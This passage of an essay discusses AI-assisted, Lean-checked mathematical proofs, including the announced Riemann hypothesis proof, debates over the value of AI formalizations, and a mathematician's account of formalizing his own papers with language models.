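The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the earliest proof checkers, was more hopeful. He thought that referees could leave correctness to the computer and judge whether a paper is interesting and new, according to *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025). That would also speed up publication, since referees can hold up a paper for a long time while checking its proofs, or appearing to. Interest and novelty have no formal specification, so judging them resembles the part of code review in which people decide whether anyone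 wants a change.

### Correct, but not yet understood

Mathematicians usually want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were:

1. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came with a paper that people can read.
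2. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations had a clear general strategy, but still needed a properly written paper.
3. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

All three had Lean proofs, so the order did not depend on how certain the theorems were. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to understand, though he noted that people could at least ask its human author for help. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also expected the proof to stand, but thought it would take years to extract the ideas.

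People started on this immediately. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI models to help write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. It reduces the hypothesis to one central inequality, and that inequality to 13 assumptions, none of which the guide proves outright. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. Sernau's rewriting also includes a version intended to be easier to read, which at about 300,000 lines is nearly four times as long as the compact one. Because the theorem was already certain, these readers could concentrate on how the argument works instead of looking for a fatal mistake.

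Someone who only needs the result can use it without waiting for them. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. The guarantee is now unconditional, and users of the test don't need to know why the hypothesis is true.

Avigad and colleagues, who include Buzzard and several other experienced Lean users, worry most about proofs that add nothing except correctness. They argue that when a theorem isn't in doubt, the value of formalizing it lies in what people can do with the formal proof. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof about packing spheres that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team tried to clean up the AI's code, found it wasn't worth the trouble, and threw it away, though they still used plenty of AI to write their own version.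 Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either, and think that a bad formalization of known mathematics is worse than none.

They don't object to AI-written mathematics as such. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians could understand these results and build on them.

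In the talk *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) asked whether proofs produced at the push of a button might impede mathematicians' understanding if the proofs were terrible. The events of 2026 don't settle this. The Riemann proof has given people something new to understand, while the abandoned sphere-packing code mostly gave them extra work. Lean accepts both kinds of proof, so somebody has to decide whether a valid proof is worth keeping.

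### Using Lean on one's own papers

Mathematicians can also use AI and Lean to check their own papers, whose arguments they already understand. Taylor (2026) describes doing this in *Lean for the working mathematician*. He had little programming experience when he took a course on Lean in autumn 2025, missed several lectures and believes he was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 a colleague suggested that language models could now formalize their papers. Within a month they had two joint papers in Lean, and more than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same.

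Taylor uses Lean in two main ways. He lets a model write all the code with little guidance when he wants to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct. When he wants to explore the structure of a long proof, he guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. He thinks formalizing by hand, to Mathlib's standards, gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces people to find the best way to state and prove it.

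He also uses formal proofs as checkpoints. He explains that a differential equations paper of more than 100 pages typically has five or six nearly independent parts that must all fit together at the end, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Once Lean has checked a part, its authors can take bigger risks with the others, long before a referee sees the paper.

One of Taylor's colleagues, David Muñoz-Lahoz, has built a shared Lean library for their field, the theory of Banach lattices. With AI, he formalized the core theory within two months. Such a library can give a small field definitions to rely on, as Mathlib does for the zeta function, if people read them as carefully.

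Taylor says about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his theorems are stated correctly in Lean. This is much more encouraging than Siu and colleagues' experiment on reading specifications. Taylor has the advantage of knowing exactly what his theorems should mean, and he can compare every condition with his paper. But his confidence is his own assessment, and the people who wrote CLEVER's specifications also knew what they meant, yet half of those specifications were wrong. Taylor's colleagues could easily test his assessment by having someone else read the Lean statements without the paper and write down what they mean.
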